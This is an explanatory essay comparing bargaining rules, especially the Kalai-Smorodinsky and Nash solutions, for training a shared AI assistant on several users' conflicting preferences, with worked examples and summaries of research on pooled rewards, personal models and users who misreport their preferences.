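The sequence of models that training passes through does contain the KS lottery. Each round with B raises the logarithm of the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 0.15η, and each round with A lowers it by η. The weights can stay near the tie only if there are 20 rounds with B for every 3 with A, which is the ratio in the KS lottery. A developer could therefore save many versions during training and draw one at random for each request. Using only the last version would be wrong, since it recommends the same plan every Saturday. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM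 Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a training method whose final model converges, for a related problem in which some objectives are constraints.

A penalty on divergence from the reference model also breaks the tie. Suppose the reference model suggests A, B and C equally often, and β is 0.01. If we keep the best cases at 10 and 4, a weight of 0.636 for Ana produces a single model that suggests A 13% of the time and B 87%. But the weight has to be very precise. The model suggests A 2% of the time at a weight of 0.62, and 89% at 0.67.

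*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when the penalty for divergence is weak, a model trained on one weighted sum of criteria concentrates on the responses that are best for those weights. If a different response is best under other weights, the model does worse under them than a system that generates candidates first and then applies the weights.

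A higher β makes the model less sensitive but keeps it closer to the reference model. With β at 0.1, Ana's weight is 0.54, the friends also get two films on 9% of Saturdays, and each has a relative gain of 0.63 instead of 0.65.

Applying the weights afterwards is an option for language models too. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A shared assistant could use the weighted sum of relative gains as that reward, and the developer would only have to change the weights when a user joined or left. With fixed weights, the assistant would still favour either A or B whenever both were candidates, so it would have to vary the weights between requests.

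### What the derivation leaves out

Everything above assumes that training can find the best model for given weights. In practice, training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps and may stop at a worse model. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about a related approach to training on several rewards. The approach's convergence guarantee assumes a convex target and exact best responses, but developers optimise a non-convex network with an approximate, learned value function, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

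If training falls short by different amounts for different users, the measured relative gains will be wrong. The update would then keep raising the weight of a user whose estimated best case is unattainable, leaving the other users worse off. Errors in the learned rewards would have a similar effect.

The best cases also take a lot of compute to find. Each requires a separate training run on one user's reward, so a group of four needs four extra runs before the main one starts. That may be acceptable for four companies that share a model, but not for a million people. A developer could estimate the best cases with less compute from the tilt formula, by sampling responses from the reference model and reweighting them by one user's scores. The estimate becomes unreliable when the limit on divergence is loose, because it then depends on a few rare responses. It also leaves out the condition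 that no other user may fall below the fallback.

Finally, J_i is an average over prompts. This allows trades like the one Ana and Ben made between Saturdays and dinners, but it also means that users with equal relative gains overall can be treated very unequally on any particular topic, and that the mix of prompts in the training data affects what each user gets.

### Measuring progress against specialists

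Some developers already measure a model's progress on each objective against a specialist model. *APEX* (2026) does this for image generation, with four measures of quality in place of four users. The measures are the legibility of text in the picture (OCR), predicted human preference (PickScore), technical quality (DeQA) and beauty. The base model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and specialists trained on a single objective set the upper bounds for OCR and PickScore.

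| Model | OCR | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| OCR specialist | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

With the base model as the fallback and the specialists as the best cases, the fixed weights achieve relative gains of 88% on OCR and 50% on PickScore. APEX achieves 73% and 72%, almost exactly the equal gains that the KS rule would require on these two objectives.

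This is partly luck, because APEX doesn't aim for equal relative gains. It computes each objective's weight from three factors: how strongly the model's parameters currently respond to that objective, how much the objective conflicts with the others, and how far it is from its upper bound. The third factor divides the remaining distance by the upper bound, not by the distance from the base model to the bound. At the start, when every relative gain is 0, this ratio is 36% for OCR but about 7% for PickScore. Removing the third factor lowered the combined score by about 10% in a test.

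That combined score, called hypervolume, is the product of a model's improvements over the base model when there is only one model to assess, which is the quantity the Nash solution maximises. On this measure, APEX scores about eleven times as high as the fixed weights, and the OCR specialist scores 0 because it is worse than the base model on two objectives. The headline result of *APEX* therefore compares Nash products, and it comes from a single training run of each method on one base model.

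The OCR specialist's score of 0.92 isn't a valid best case for the KS rule, because the specialist got worse on DeQA and Aesthetic, and the 1975 definition allows no such losses. DeQA and Aesthetic had no specialists, so their upper bounds were guesses based on the scores seen in practice. The guess for DeQA corresponds to 4.30, but APEX reached 4.42, a relative gain of about 150%, though the guess and the final score may refer to different sets of prompts. A rule that equalises relative gains would have treated DeQA as nearly satisfied when there was still a lot to gain.

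The experiment also shows that rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence on training. OCR scores vary more from picture to picture than the others, so they dominated training under fixed weights, even after they had stopped improving. *APEX* corrects this by standardising each reward across the pictures generated for the same prompt. If a language model were trained on a simple average of users' rewards, users whose reward models give more widely spread scores would have the same advantage.

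### Splitting the revenue from a shared model

The KS rule also appears in work on AI companies, where the parties bargain over money rather than a model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) considers a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to one field, such as law or medicine. The two companies first bargain over the generalist's share δ of the revenue, and if they don't agree, both get nothing. If they agree, the generalist decides how much to invest in the model, and then the specialist decides how much to improve it.

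In the simplest version, revenue equals the quality of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of its contribution. If the generalist's cost factor is c₀ and the specialist's is c₁, the generalist contributes δ/(2c₀) and the specialist contributes (1 − δ)/(2c₁). This is because each company invests until a further improvement would cost more than it adds to that company's revenue.

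Suppose the specialist's costs are four times as high as the generalist's. The generalist would like to keep all the revenue. If the specialist set the terms, it would still leave the generalist 43%, because a generalist with no share would build nothing. The KS solution gives the generalist 76% of the revenue, and each company then makes about 67% of its largest possible profit. The generalist's share would be 62% under the egalitarian solution, 69% under Nash and 80% under the utilitarian rule.

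Laufer and colleagues find that the companies share revenue even when their costs are extremely unequal, except under the utilitarian rule, which then gives all the revenue to the company with the lower costs. If the specialist's costs are so high that it contributes almost nothing, the KS solution still gives it 20% of the revenue, because it can refuse to agree and there would then be no product to sell.

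The application avoids most of the difficulties of using the rule in training. Profits are in a common currency, the fallback is the actual outcome if talks fail, and each company can calculate its best case from the cost functions, which the model assumes are public. The companies can also reject the rule if they can negotiate something better, while the users of a model trained with it would mostly have no say.

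## Rival training rules and separate models for each user

The KS training objective has so far only been derived, while most of its rivals have been tested in at least a small experiment. The most widely used rival, a single reward model fitted to all users' pooled comparisons, is also the least deliberately chosen.

### The lottery inside a pooled reward model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) worked out which voting rule this amounts to. If a model chooses between two responses with the probabilities it has learned, its average effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if the developer drew a labeller at random for each question and followed that person's choice.

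At the best fit, the model's average choices match the labellers' on every feature the model uses, and the result depends on this match. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, so two systems that match on the features also give each person the same welfare. They also assume that users ask the same mix of questions that the labellers saw.

If 60 people want to see a film and 40 want to play chess, such a model suggests the film 60% of the time. The Nash solution gives the same split, while the KS solution gives each side half. The second stage of training usually removes most of this randomness. The film's score is 0.41 higher than that of chess, and with equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1, a model trained to maximise the score suggests the film 98% of the time. The random labeller therefore describes the probabilities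 that pooling produces, while the Borda ranking that Halpern and colleagues found describes which response the model favours once training pushes it towards the highest score.

A labeller who contributes twice as many comparisons has twice the influence, so developers set people's weights when they recruit labellers, whether they mean to or not.

Pooling can also fail to identify a compromise, because opposite rankings cancel out. If Ana and Ben compare the Saturday plans without error, all three plans get the same score. A model that picks among them at random gives Ana a relative gain of 53% and Ben 58%, although both could have had 65%.

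Picking a labeller at random also ignores how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose nine people prefer one response by 1 unit each, while a tenth prefers the other by 10. A random labeller picks the first response 90% of the time, which gives a lower total on average than tossing a coin. The KS solution tosses the coin in this example, so it does only a little better than the random labeller. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, drawing a person at random can lose almost all of the achievable total.

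As an alternative, they propose maximising total utility subject to a floor for each person, for example that nobody ends up worse off than under a model that chooses at random. The solution again maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for exactly those people who would otherwise fall below their floor. If each person's floor is a fraction t of the most they could gain, and the designer raises t as far as possible, the result is close to the KS solution. It differs only in that a person's best case may leave others below the fallback.

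They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Maximising the total, the pooled reward and the random draw each left some people worse off than under random choice. Floors prevented this, but the average gain fell as the floors rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of this fall. The problem of the lone chess player therefore also appears in real data, though this result comes from a simplified model that describes each response with 15 features.

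### Helping the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, trains directly for the worst-off group. The paper proves that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with unusual preferences. The lower bound on the error is higher for more distinctive groups and falls as the group's share of the data grows.

Their method first sorts users into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. Then, in each round of training, it updates the language model for the group with the lowest expected reward.

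In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, a short review can easily be positive, so the two groups' preferences conflicted little.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When the two groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group had ten times as many users, the model's accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often each group's preferred style won against the original model.

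| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, ten times as many in group A | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Group B would have been better off with the original model than with the one trained on data that group A dominated. The majority lost nothing under MaxMin-RLHF in this comparison. However, GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

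The method compares expected rewards, not relative gains, which causes a worse problem than arbitrary units. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores changes none of the predictions about him, but it would make his utilities for the Saturday plans 10, 13 and 14. Ana's score would never exceed Ben's, so a rule that maximises the smallest score would choose the long hike every week. A developer can fix this by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, which gives the egalitarian solution. Also dividing each gain by the group's largest possible gain gives the KS solution.

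Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) analysed three objectives in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*: the product of the parties' gains, the sum of their rewards, and the smallest gain. In their opening example, as in the Saturday plans, pooled comparisons can't distinguish a compromise from either side's favourite. As a result, the average reward is below 2/3, although the compromise would give everyone nearly 1.

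The work is theoretical and asks how much data each objective needs. With M parties, n comparisons from each, and preferences that vary along r shared dimensions, the main term in the error bound for all three objectives is proportional to

M × r / √n

If the number of parties, M, doubles, each party must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. A matching lower bound for the product also grows in proportion to M, so this growth is not just a weakness of the proof. The sum needs data on fewer kinds of response than the product because it doesn't require a zero point for each party.

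Zhong and colleagues set that zero point at the response each party likes least. This is risky because an option that nobody would choose can then change the result, as in relative utilitarianism. With the dawn marathon on the list, both the product and the smallest gain are highest with two films every Saturday, which is Ana's least favourite of the three original plans. Zhong and colleagues also mention the reward under a reference model as a possible zero point, which seems much better.

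Their product also rules out trades between topics, because they multiply the gains for each prompt separately and then average the products. If Ana gets her way on prompts about Saturdays and Ben gets his on prompts about dinner, each prompt leaves one of them with no gain, so every product is 0. The objective would rate this arrangement no higher than giving Ana everything.

### The case for averaging

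In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use the problem of Ben's extra 10 points to argue for averaging. They consider rules that combine the scores different types of user give a response into one number. They require that the resulting ranking of responses not depend on which of several equally accurate sets of scores the developer uses. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Adding a constant to one type's scores changes every response's sum by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. They conclude that the smallest score and the product of scores are unsuitable, and they recommend the plain average.

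The theorem covers only rules that use a single response's scores, so it does not rule out the KS or Nash solutions in their proper form. Those solutions use each user's gain over a fallback, which is the difference between two responses' scores, so a constant added to both scores cancels out. The argument is therefore a good reason to include a fallback, but it doesn't show that averaging is the only option.

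Averaging also requires a common scale, which reward models don't provide. When a user answers erratically, the model's scores for that user are closer together, so that user has less influence on the average.

The stronger part of the work is its criticism of pooling. A pooled model ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, so its top-ranked response can change when the developer samples different alternatives. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating each possible answer as a response. Even with unlimited data, changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked response for 136.

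Their summarisation example shows what is at stake. Three equally common types of user value summaries as follows.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling favours the medium summary, though types A and B barely like it and its average reward is only 1, compared with 1.33 for either the short or the long summary. Shirali and colleagues call this result "mediocrity promotion". However, if the assistant alternates between short and long summaries, type C never gets any reward.

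Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to find the average, because they don't show which answers came from the same type of person. If every type labels every comparison, one method is to keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. When the types answer independently, the odds that they all prefer the first response, rather than all preferring the second, are e raised to the sum of their score differences. The unanimous answers therefore give the sum, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average.

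In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But it discards every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such comparisons and reliably finds the best policy must also discard every disagreement. Their practical alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type and average the scores. A developer with those models could compute relative gains just as easily.

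### Shares in proportion to numbers

Another approach drops utilities and gives each response a probability proportional to the number of people who like it best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* without knowing who supplied which comparison.

Anonymous comparisons give an upper limit on how many people rank a response first, but not the exact number. If only a third of people prefer a short summary to a medium one, at most a third can rank the short one first. For each response, Kim and colleagues find u, the smallest share of people who prefer it to any one alternative, and set the response's probability to u divided by the sum of all the u's. Every response therefore gets a probability of at least the share of people who rank it first, divided by that sum.

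If type C splits evenly between short and long, u is 1/3 for the short summary, 2/3 for the medium and 1/3 for the long, which gives probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each summary's true share is a third, so each gets at least 75% of its share. The next table compares this rule with others. The fallback is no summary at all, which is worth 0 to everyone.

| Rule | Short, medium, long | Relative gains (A, B, C) |
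|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward with a weak penalty | 0%, 100%, 0% | 25%, 25%, 100% |
| Smallest absolute gain | 0%, 100%, 0% | 25%, 25%, 100% |
| Average reward | 50%, 0%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| User drawn at random | 33%, 33%, 33% | 42%, 42%, 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | 25%, 50%, 25% | 38%, 38%, 50% |
| Nash | 17%, 67%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 67% |
| KS | 30%, 40%, 30% | 40%, 40%, 40% |

The last four rules give fairly similar results here because the three types are equally common. The results differ more when some types are more common than others. With 100 film-goers and one chess player, the system would suggest chess once in 101 evenings under the method of Kim and colleagues or the Nash solution, but every other evening under the KS solution.

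The proportional rule's recommendations are less popular than those of pooled training. Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how often each rule's recommendation beat a random film. Pooled training won 78% of these comparisons but gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. The proportional rule won 60%, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. A setting in the method lets the developer move gradually between the two rules.

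The results for language models were less impressive. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on comparisons that GPT-4.1 made on behalf of users with different levels of expertise. The least well represented group got 14% of its proportional share, compared with 13% under a standard method. When the groups differed in preferred style, the figures were 50% and 38%. These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 also judged which group each response suited.

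### Repeated retraining

A compromise can also emerge without anyone choosing a rule. Developers increasingly train models on text and images from earlier models, and people select which outputs to keep. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) study what happens when these people have different preferences.

In the model studied by Falahati and colleagues, each round starts with a batch of candidate outputs. One of two reward functions, chosen with probabilities q and 1 − q, determines which candidate is kept, and the developer retrains the model on the outputs that are kept. With a single reward function, this process gradually eliminates everything except the highest-scoring outputs. With two, Falahati and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring outputs under each function can survive. If these two groups are far apart and all other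 outputs keep becoming less likely, the model ends up producing outputs from the first group with a probability close to q.

They show that this is a weighted Nash solution among mixtures of the two favourites, if each side's fallback is what it would get from the other's favourite. This follows easily, whatever the rewards are. If α is the probability of the first favourite, the first side's gain is proportional to α and the second side's to 1 − α, so the weighted product is largest at α = q. Drawing one side at random with the same weights would give the same result. On these mixtures, the KS solution is half and half, regardless of q.

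Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities for the Saturday plans are the two rewards, each used half the time. An idealised version of the process then settles on about 51% long hikes and 49% double films, and the compromise of a walk and film disappears. The chance that a candidate is kept is proportional to e raised to its reward, so when Ana's reward is used, a plan worth 10 to her is about 55 times as likely to be kept as one worth 6.

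If each friend's utilities are divided by their own best-case utility, their preferences stay the same, but the process settles on the walk and film every week. This happens because each idealised round raises a weighted product of the average values of e^reward, not of the average rewards. The process therefore lacks the scale invariance that makes the Nash solution attractive.

The experiments also fit the Nash description only loosely. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator with two rewards that favoured different kinds of picture. Both kinds survived when the rewards had equal weights. With weights of 30% and 70%, the theory predicts a 30/70 mixture, but the reported diversity was so low that over 99% of the pictures must have been of one kind. This process may therefore fail to protect a minority.

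### Offering several responses

All these rules assume that the model gives everyone the same response, or draws one from the same lottery. If the model instead offers k responses and lets each user choose, a simple argument proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the users want.

In a game with k + 1 players, each player submits a response to the same prompt and tries to have it picked as the favourite of a randomly chosen user. If the list of possible responses is finite, the game has an equilibrium in which all the players draw their responses from the same lottery. Each player then wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and no player can improve on that by switching to another response. So if an assistant draws k responses from that lottery, a randomly chosen user prefers the best of them to any given rival response with probability at least k/(k + 1). That is 67% for two responses,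 80% for four and 90% for nine.

No method can guarantee more, because if every ranking of a very long list of responses is equally common among users, 1/(k + 1) of them will prefer any given new response to all k on offer.

The guarantee assumes that the developer knows how often users would choose each response from any selection, and that users read all k responses and recognise the best one. It also holds only on average over users. When 60 people want a film and 40 want chess, the equilibrium lottery for two responses gives each response an 80% chance of being the film and a 20% chance of being chess. The chess players then get at least one chess suggestion in only 36% of cases. A selection of one film and one game of chess would be better, since it would include everybody's favourite.

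The guarantee is even weaker for small minorities. An assistant serving 100 film-goers and one chess player could offer 100 film suggestions and no chess without violating it. The guarantee requires the lottery to include a group's favourite only when the group's share of users exceeds 1/(k + 1).

The same game is a crude model of competition between companies that each offer one assistant. If users can compare the assistants and the companies only want to be chosen, some company will serve a large minority. The single chess player would be served only if more than 101 companies competed. Real companies can charge higher prices for a specialised product, so competition might serve small groups better than it does in this model, at least those that can pay.

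### A model for each user

With personal models, users also don't have to search a menu. In the summarisation example, three separate models would give each type of user its favourite length and a relative gain of 100%, compared with 40% under the KS solution.

The difficulty is learning each person's preferences from a small number of comparisons. The analysis by Zhong and colleagues suggests that pooling users' comparisons can help, even if the final models are separate. If all users' preferences vary along the same r dimensions, the number of comparisons needed from each person depends mainly on r², not on the full number of features. With 10 shared dimensions and 4,096 features, each person would need to make about 40 times fewer comparisons.

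This saving is smaller for people with unusual preferences. The theorem assumes that users' preferences spread fairly evenly over the shared dimensions, and a taste found in one user in a hundred fits that assumption poorly. If the shared dimensions omit the taste, that user's personal model stays wrong no matter how many comparisons they make. Personal models may well be least accurate for the users who differ most from the average, even though those users have the most to gain from them.

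Sorting users into a few types has a similar weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues' method assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds, but their experiment had two groups of equal size, and they set the number of groups to two. A small third group would have had to share a reward model with one of the others.

Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a single policy even when users' preferences differ. First, the user's type may be unknown, as with a new account. Second, in some cases a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, wanting to hear that a false rumour is true doesn't entitle a user to a model that confirms it.

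### Decisions that stay shared

Menus and personal models don't determine what a group should do together. Four friends still have to agree on one trip, whether each gets a perfect personal itinerary or they all get a menu of five. The same problem arises with any other shared output or budget, with a model's default behaviour, and with requests that affect outsiders. Personal models can inform these decisions by estimating what each user would gain from every option, but somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the estimates.

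The KS solution is a serious candidate for small groups of equals. It is much harder to accept for default behaviour and refusals, which affect millions of people, because it does not account for how many people are on each side.

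## Unknown and misreported preferences

The examples so far assume the assistant knows exactly how much Ana and Ben value each plan. A real assistant would have to estimate this from their choices and answers. Its estimates would contain errors, and either friend could gain by misleading it.

### What the assistant has to learn

The KS solution puts each user's fallback at 0 and best case at 1, so the assistant only needs to know where the other plans fall on that scale. Among the Saturday plans, the walk and film (B) scores 0.6 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben.

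One way to find these numbers is to offer gambles. The assistant could ask Ana whether she would rather have B for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of the long hike (A) and a 50% chance of a day at home. She would choose B. If the chance of the hike were 75%, she would choose the gamble, so her number for B is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question can halve the range, and about ten questions are enough to get within 0.001.

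Few people would enjoy answering such questions, so developers usually fit rewards to simple comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind ordinary reward models. Suppose Ana chooses y over y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c(u(y) − u(y′))))

where u is her utility and c measures how consistently she chooses. The fitted reward is then c × u, plus a constant. Her comparisons reveal this product but not its two parts, because someone who cares a lot and answers carelessly produces the same data as someone who cares little and answers carefully.

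If c is 1, Ana's rewards for A, B and staying at home are 10, 6 and 0, and she picks A over B 98% of the time. If c is 0.25, the rewards are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and she picks A over B 73% of the time. This would cut her influence under averaging, but dividing by the best-case gain removes c:

(r(B) − r(home)) / (r(A) − r(home)) = 6c / 10c = 0.6

This works only if c is the same for all of Ana's choices. Suppose she thinks carefully when one of the options is staying at home (c = 1) but answers quickly when comparing two outings (c = 0.25). The assistant has compared B with staying at home and A with B, so it estimates her utility at 6 for B and 7 for A. Plan B then seems to give her 86% of her best-case utility. As a result, the KS solution shifts in Ben's favour, and Ana's true utility drops from 6.52 to 5.42.

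Very consistent users cause a different problem, because the model estimates the strength of a preference from how often a person goes against it. A person who never does reveals only a ranking. With c at 1, Ana would pick staying at home over B once in about 400 comparisons. After 100 comparisons, there is a 78% chance that she has never done so, in which case the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite. Developers can avoid infinite rewards by penalising large ones, but the size of the difference then depends partly on the penalty. Asking Ana to compare B with a gamble she likes about equally would be much more informative.

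### Overestimated best cases

Dividing by the best-case gain makes the result depend on an estimate that tends to be too high. To find Ana's best case, the assistant looks for the plan with the highest estimated reward, and it is likely to have overestimated that plan's reward.

Suppose the assistant can choose among 100 long hikes, each worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben. Its estimates of Ana's utility have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 12.5. Plan B now seems to give Ana only 48% of her best case, so the KS solution includes more hikes. The extra hikes raise her true utility from 6.52 to 6.85 and lower Ben's from 2.61 to 2.36.

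The Nash solution moves less, from (6, 3) to about (6.15, 2.88), and it wouldn't have moved at all if the highest estimate had been 12 or less. The KS solution also changes little if the assistant overestimates both friends' best cases by the same percentage. Otherwise, it shifts towards whoever has the larger percentage error, often a user with little data or many similar favourites.

Training a language model on Ana's reward model has the same effect, because training shifts the language model toward responses with high scores, including those the reward model overrates. A developer can reduce the bias by splitting Ana's comparisons in two, finding her best case with a reward model fitted to one half, and scoring it with a reward model fitted to the other. Chance errors in the first half then no longer raise the estimate. Errors that both reward models share, such as a tendency to overrate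 long answers, would remain.

Cautious estimates create a bias in the other direction. If the assistant puts Ana's best case at 8 to be safe, the KS solution is plan B, and she gets 6 instead of 6.52. A cautious developer would therefore give less to the users it has the least data about.

### Bargaining without utilities

Another approach avoids estimating utilities. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, consider a mediator who has to choose a point in some space, such as a division of money among stocks. From any point, the mediator can learn only the direction each agent would most like to move, not how much the agent would gain.

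They prove that no algorithm with access only to these directions can find the KS solution, or the Nash solution, in every problem that meets the usual assumptions. The proof compares two problems. In the first, two agents have to agree on a number x between 0 and 1. One agent's loss is x², the other's is (1 − x)², and each has a loss of 1 if they don't agree. By symmetry, the KS and Nash solutions are both x = 0.5.

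If the first agent's cost is changed to x⁴, this agent still wants x as low as possible and the other still wants it as high as possible, so the directions are the same at every point. An algorithm that is given only directions must return the same answer to both problems. But the KS solution moves to x = 0.618 and the Nash solution to about 0.596, so the algorithm is wrong on at least one of the two problems.

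The KS solution is still responding to something relevant. If utility represents how people choose among gambles, an agent with disutility x⁴ has different preferences from one with disutility x². The directions don't show this difference, but a few questions about gambles would.

As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues propose the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS. The mediator first finds each agent's favourite point x*ᵢ, then repeats the step

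new x = x + α × Σᵢ (distance from x to x*ᵢ) × (agent i's preferred direction)

where α is a small step size. The distances are essential. If every agent pulled with equal force, the two agents in the example would cancel each other out immediately, and the process would stop wherever it started. With the distances included, it stops at x = 0.5 in both versions.

Any point where DiBS stops is Pareto stationary, which roughly means that no small move helps everybody. With suitable step sizes, DiBS always converges if the agents' cost functions are smooth and curve upwards strongly enough. It treats agents symmetrically, and replacing an agent's costs with any increasing function of them doesn't change the result.

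Gupta and colleagues also prove that DiBS satisfies Nash's independence axiom in cases with a single stopping point, but they assume that no efficient point lies on the edge of the space. Without this assumption, the axiom can fail. If values of x below 0.4 become unavailable in the example, the first agent's favourite moves to 0.4 and DiBS moves from 0.5 to 0.7.

The first experiment placed ten simulated agents, split into two groups, on a plane. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and further from the other. DiBS, Nash and KS all produced reasonable formations. The researchers then squared one group's costs while keeping their signs, which preserved each agent's ranking of the outcomes. The Nash and KS formations shifted heavily in that group's favour, but the DiBS formation stayed balanced.

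In the second experiment, ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and the mediator inferred their preferred directions from comparisons between portfolios. More comparisons brought the result closer to what exact directions would have given. Even with very few comparisons, the result was usually closer to that target than the starting point was, though this is a low bar. Each run could take 1,000 steps, and the most accurate version used 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. No person would answer that many questions, though software standing in for an investor might.

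DiBS avoids the arbitrary units of utility, but its result depends on the units used to measure the options. Suppose Ana wants music at 60 decibels and Ben wants it at 80. DiBS chooses 70 decibels if the mediator measures volume in decibels, and about 77 decibels if the mediator uses watts. DiBS also ignores the fallback, so a user can end up worse off than with no agreement.

### Asking fewer questions

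People usually find it easier to accept or reject a proposal than to attach numbers to it. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) uses such answers to find a lottery that meets everybody's minimum standard, or to prove that none exists. In one of its examples, each of three options falls short of somebody's minimum, but a lottery over them with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the three people expected utilities of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, above their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

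Their method proposes a lottery and asks people whether they accept it until someone rejects it, then works out which lotteries that person would accept. If the person accepts one option and rejects another, their answer changes exactly once as probability shifts between the two, so the method can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of probabilities. The second person in the example accepts a mixture of the first two options if the second has a probability of at least 62.5%. With m options, m − 1 such points describe everything this person would accept. The method then proposes a lottery that everyone it has studied so far would accept, and continues until all accept or no lottery can meet all the requirements.

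With n people, m options and a precision of ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε). Most people need to answer at least once, but the method studies in detail only those who object. If there are many more people than options, a randomised version studies, on average, only a small fraction of the people in detail.

An assistant could adapt this method to find the KS solution. It could ask Ana whether a lottery is at least as good as a 60% chance of her best case and a 40% chance of her fallback, instead of asking whether the lottery is acceptable. The users' answers show whether a relative gain of 60% is possible, and the assistant can find the highest possible percentage by bisection. It doesn't need to compare one person's utilities with another's, but it needs to know each person's best case.

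In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask whose preferences a developer should learn about next. A language model uses each person's profile to predict their choices in a set of comparisons, and the developer can collect real answers to only some of those comparisons. Each person's accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error of the predictions, and a real answer removes the error on the comparison it answers.

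WAPA repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest predicted improvement in a weighted total of these scores. It estimates the likely errors from other models' predictions. One setting controls how much priority the worst-predicted people get, ranging from maximising average accuracy to maximising accuracy for the worst-predicted person.

In experiments with four collections of role-played users, the developer obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons, giving priority to a chosen group and to people the model predicted badly. Models trained on the resulting data closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The preferences were synthetic, so real people may be harder to predict.

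The KS solution depends on each user's best case and on the plans in the final lottery, though, so accuracy about those matters more than average accuracy. An assistant could learn exactly how Ana compares two plans that nobody would choose without getting any closer to the right result.

### What a lie is worth

So far, users have answered honestly. Suppose Ana instead tells the assistant that plan B is worth 3 to her, when it is really worth 6. Plan B then seems to give her only 30% of her best case, so the KS solution includes more long hikes, and the assistant picks A 31% of the time instead of 13%. The assistant calculates a relative gain of 52% for both friends, but Ana's is really 72%.

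The next table shows the friends' true utilities after this lie and after a similar one from Ben, who claims that B is worth 2 to him when it is worth 3.

| Reports | KS (Ana, Ben) | Nash (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6.52, 2.61 | 6.00, 3.00 |
| Ana lies | 7.24, 2.07 | 7.14, 2.14 |
| Ben lies | 5.45, 3.09 | 6.00, 3.00 |
| Both lie | 5.00, 2.00 | 5.00, 2.00 |

Ana's lie gains her 0.72 under the KS solution and 1.14 under the Nash solution, while Ben's lie helps him only under the KS solution. If both lie, plan B looks so poor that the assistant tosses a coin between the long hike and the two films, and both get less than if both had been honest.

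Ana can also exaggerate too much by herself. If she claims that B is worth less than 2.5 to her, the coin toss again looks better than any mixture that includes B, and her true utility drops to 5. Her most profitable lie is to claim a value just above 2.5, which gets her about 7.33 under either rule, so she needs a fairly good idea of Ben's preferences to lie well.

A user can gain even more by lying about their fallback. If Ana falsely claims that she has an invitation worth 5 to her, the KS solution gives her 7.71. If she claims one worth 10 and the assistant believes her, she goes on the long hike every Saturday.

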